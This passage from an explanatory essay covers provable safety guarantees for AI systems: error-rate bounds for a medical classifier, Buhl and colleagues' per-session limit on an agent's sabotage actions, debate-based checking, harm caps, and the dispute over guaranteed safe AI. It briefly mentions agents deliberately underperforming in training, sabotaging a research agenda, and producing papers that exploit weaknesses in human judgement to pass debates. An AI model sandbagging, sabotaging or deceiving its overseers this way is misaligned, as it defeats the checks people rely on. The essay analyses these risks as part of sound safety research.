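4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that error rate.

A theorem would mainly support the second claim. The first also requires evidence that the models aren't deliberately avoiding good strategies during training, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain that evidence robustly.

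For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible and estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions enough for sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, at most 1 per cent of them are bad, and Z is 30. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 5 million. But if the 1 per cent is only an average over many sessions, the agent could behave perfectly in two-thirds of them and take 30 bad actions in each of the others. The limit therefore has to hold within every session. They rely on continued training to keep the error rate down, and they reset the agent's data centre between sessions so that errors can't accumulate.

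They accept that the argument fails when stakes are high. If one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe (Z = 1), retraining after the first error comes too late.

### Limiting the damage

One reply is to bound the harm from errors instead of their number. B could give each of its 100 dangerous cases a weight of 1,000 and every other case a weight of 1, for a total of about 200,000. Since PQ learning works for any test distribution, B can apply it to an artificial one in which each case's probability is proportional to its weight. Accepted errors then make up at most 1 per cent of the total weight, or about 2,000 a year, which allows two errors on dangerous cases or 2,000 on ordinary ones.

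This protects the dangerous cases well but takes far more data. To sample the artificial distribution fairly, B has to keep every dangerous record and only one in 1,000 of the others, which reduces 100,000 records to about 200. B also has to recognise a dangerous case from the record alone. Nobody has a general theory of this kind for more capable systems. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists as an open question whether a bound could connect an adversary's power to the severity of the resulting error, which might range from a typing mistake in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose.

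B could also choose a smaller ε and accept more refusals. But at 0.1 per cent, the classifier may still make 100 errors, enough to include every dangerous case. The guarantee protects against this only when it permits fewer errors than there are dangerous cases. An ε that small may require too many refusals. Even with 10 million records from each hospital, Rejectron's guarantee at 0.01 per cent allowed it to refuse more than half of A's patients.

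Repeated checking can also lower the error rate. Buhl and colleagues would use the agent's research paper only if it passed all of several debates. If each debate missed a false paper 10 per cent of the time, five independent debates would all miss it once in 100,000 times. But a paper that exploits a weakness in human judgement could pass all five.

The most dependable response for B is to limit the harm any single decision can do. For example, engineers can build a maximum dose into an infusion pump, so that a hundredfold overdose is impossible whatever the classifier predicts. If ρ is the largest loss from one decision and k is the number of decisions made before anyone can correct the system, the total loss over those decisions is at most ρ × k. With weekly reviews, k is about 1,900 at B. If an error can waste at most half an hour, the weekly loss is at most about 960 hours, regardless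 of which decisions are wrong. If an error can kill, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1,900 deaths, so B should not let the classifier act alone.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

B's guarantee concerns one treatment and has a few premises. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for far more capable systems. They argue that AI in safety-critical use should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that tests alone can't show that it does. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

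Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it, assuming the world behaves as the model describes. For an AI system that diagnoses patients, the world model would have to include the human body.

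In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of software-testing tools, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality, and would prefer developers to spend the time analysing specific threats. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars as an example. Engineers verified properties of the landing software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. One analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave most of the risk in place. Biology is even harder to model, and Dickson cites a leading simulation from 2022 that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

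Dalrymple and colleagues allow for imperfect models. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For a 99 per cent chance of safety over 100,000 decisions, ε must be about 1 in 10 million. To show by testing that a model is this accurate, B would need 30 million cases without an error. The critics are therefore right that a proof doesn't remove the burden of testing. It shifts that burden to the model, which may be an advantage because developers could reuse a well-tested model for many AI systems.

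Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, showing that a virus can't infect people might not require simulating a whole body. It could be enough to prove that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable for the sake of safety, much like a classifier's refusals. However, the proof would be wrong if the virus had a way into cells that biologists had left out of the model.

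Researchers also disagree about how far learned world models can help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn models with measurable error and argues that agents should refine and verify these models while acting. Yu's review of the field, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

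*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that every fixed verifier that never certifies a violation must fail to certify some acceptable cases once they are complex enough. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under its strict definitions, a system that never makes false claims, and that people assume never does, can't always match human ability. A valid certificate remains as reliable as before, but these results imply that such systems must sometimes refuse or fall short, so someone still has to handle the remaining cases.

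The two sides concede much to each other. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, and they want tests and proofs to develop side by side. Ammann doesn't promise complete safety and considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dickson accepts that verification is useful for software, and would find rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable than guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be used as part of a wider set of methods.

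The main programme to grow out of these ideas has since moved towards this common ground. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since 2024, but it cancelled plans for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

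Six months later, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, made cybersecurity the initial focus. Ammann also observes that as AI takes over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Engineers can write much of a firewall's specifications and assumptions as precise rules about software. B's hardest premises concern surgeons and patients, and its doctors will have to keep checking them against outcomes.
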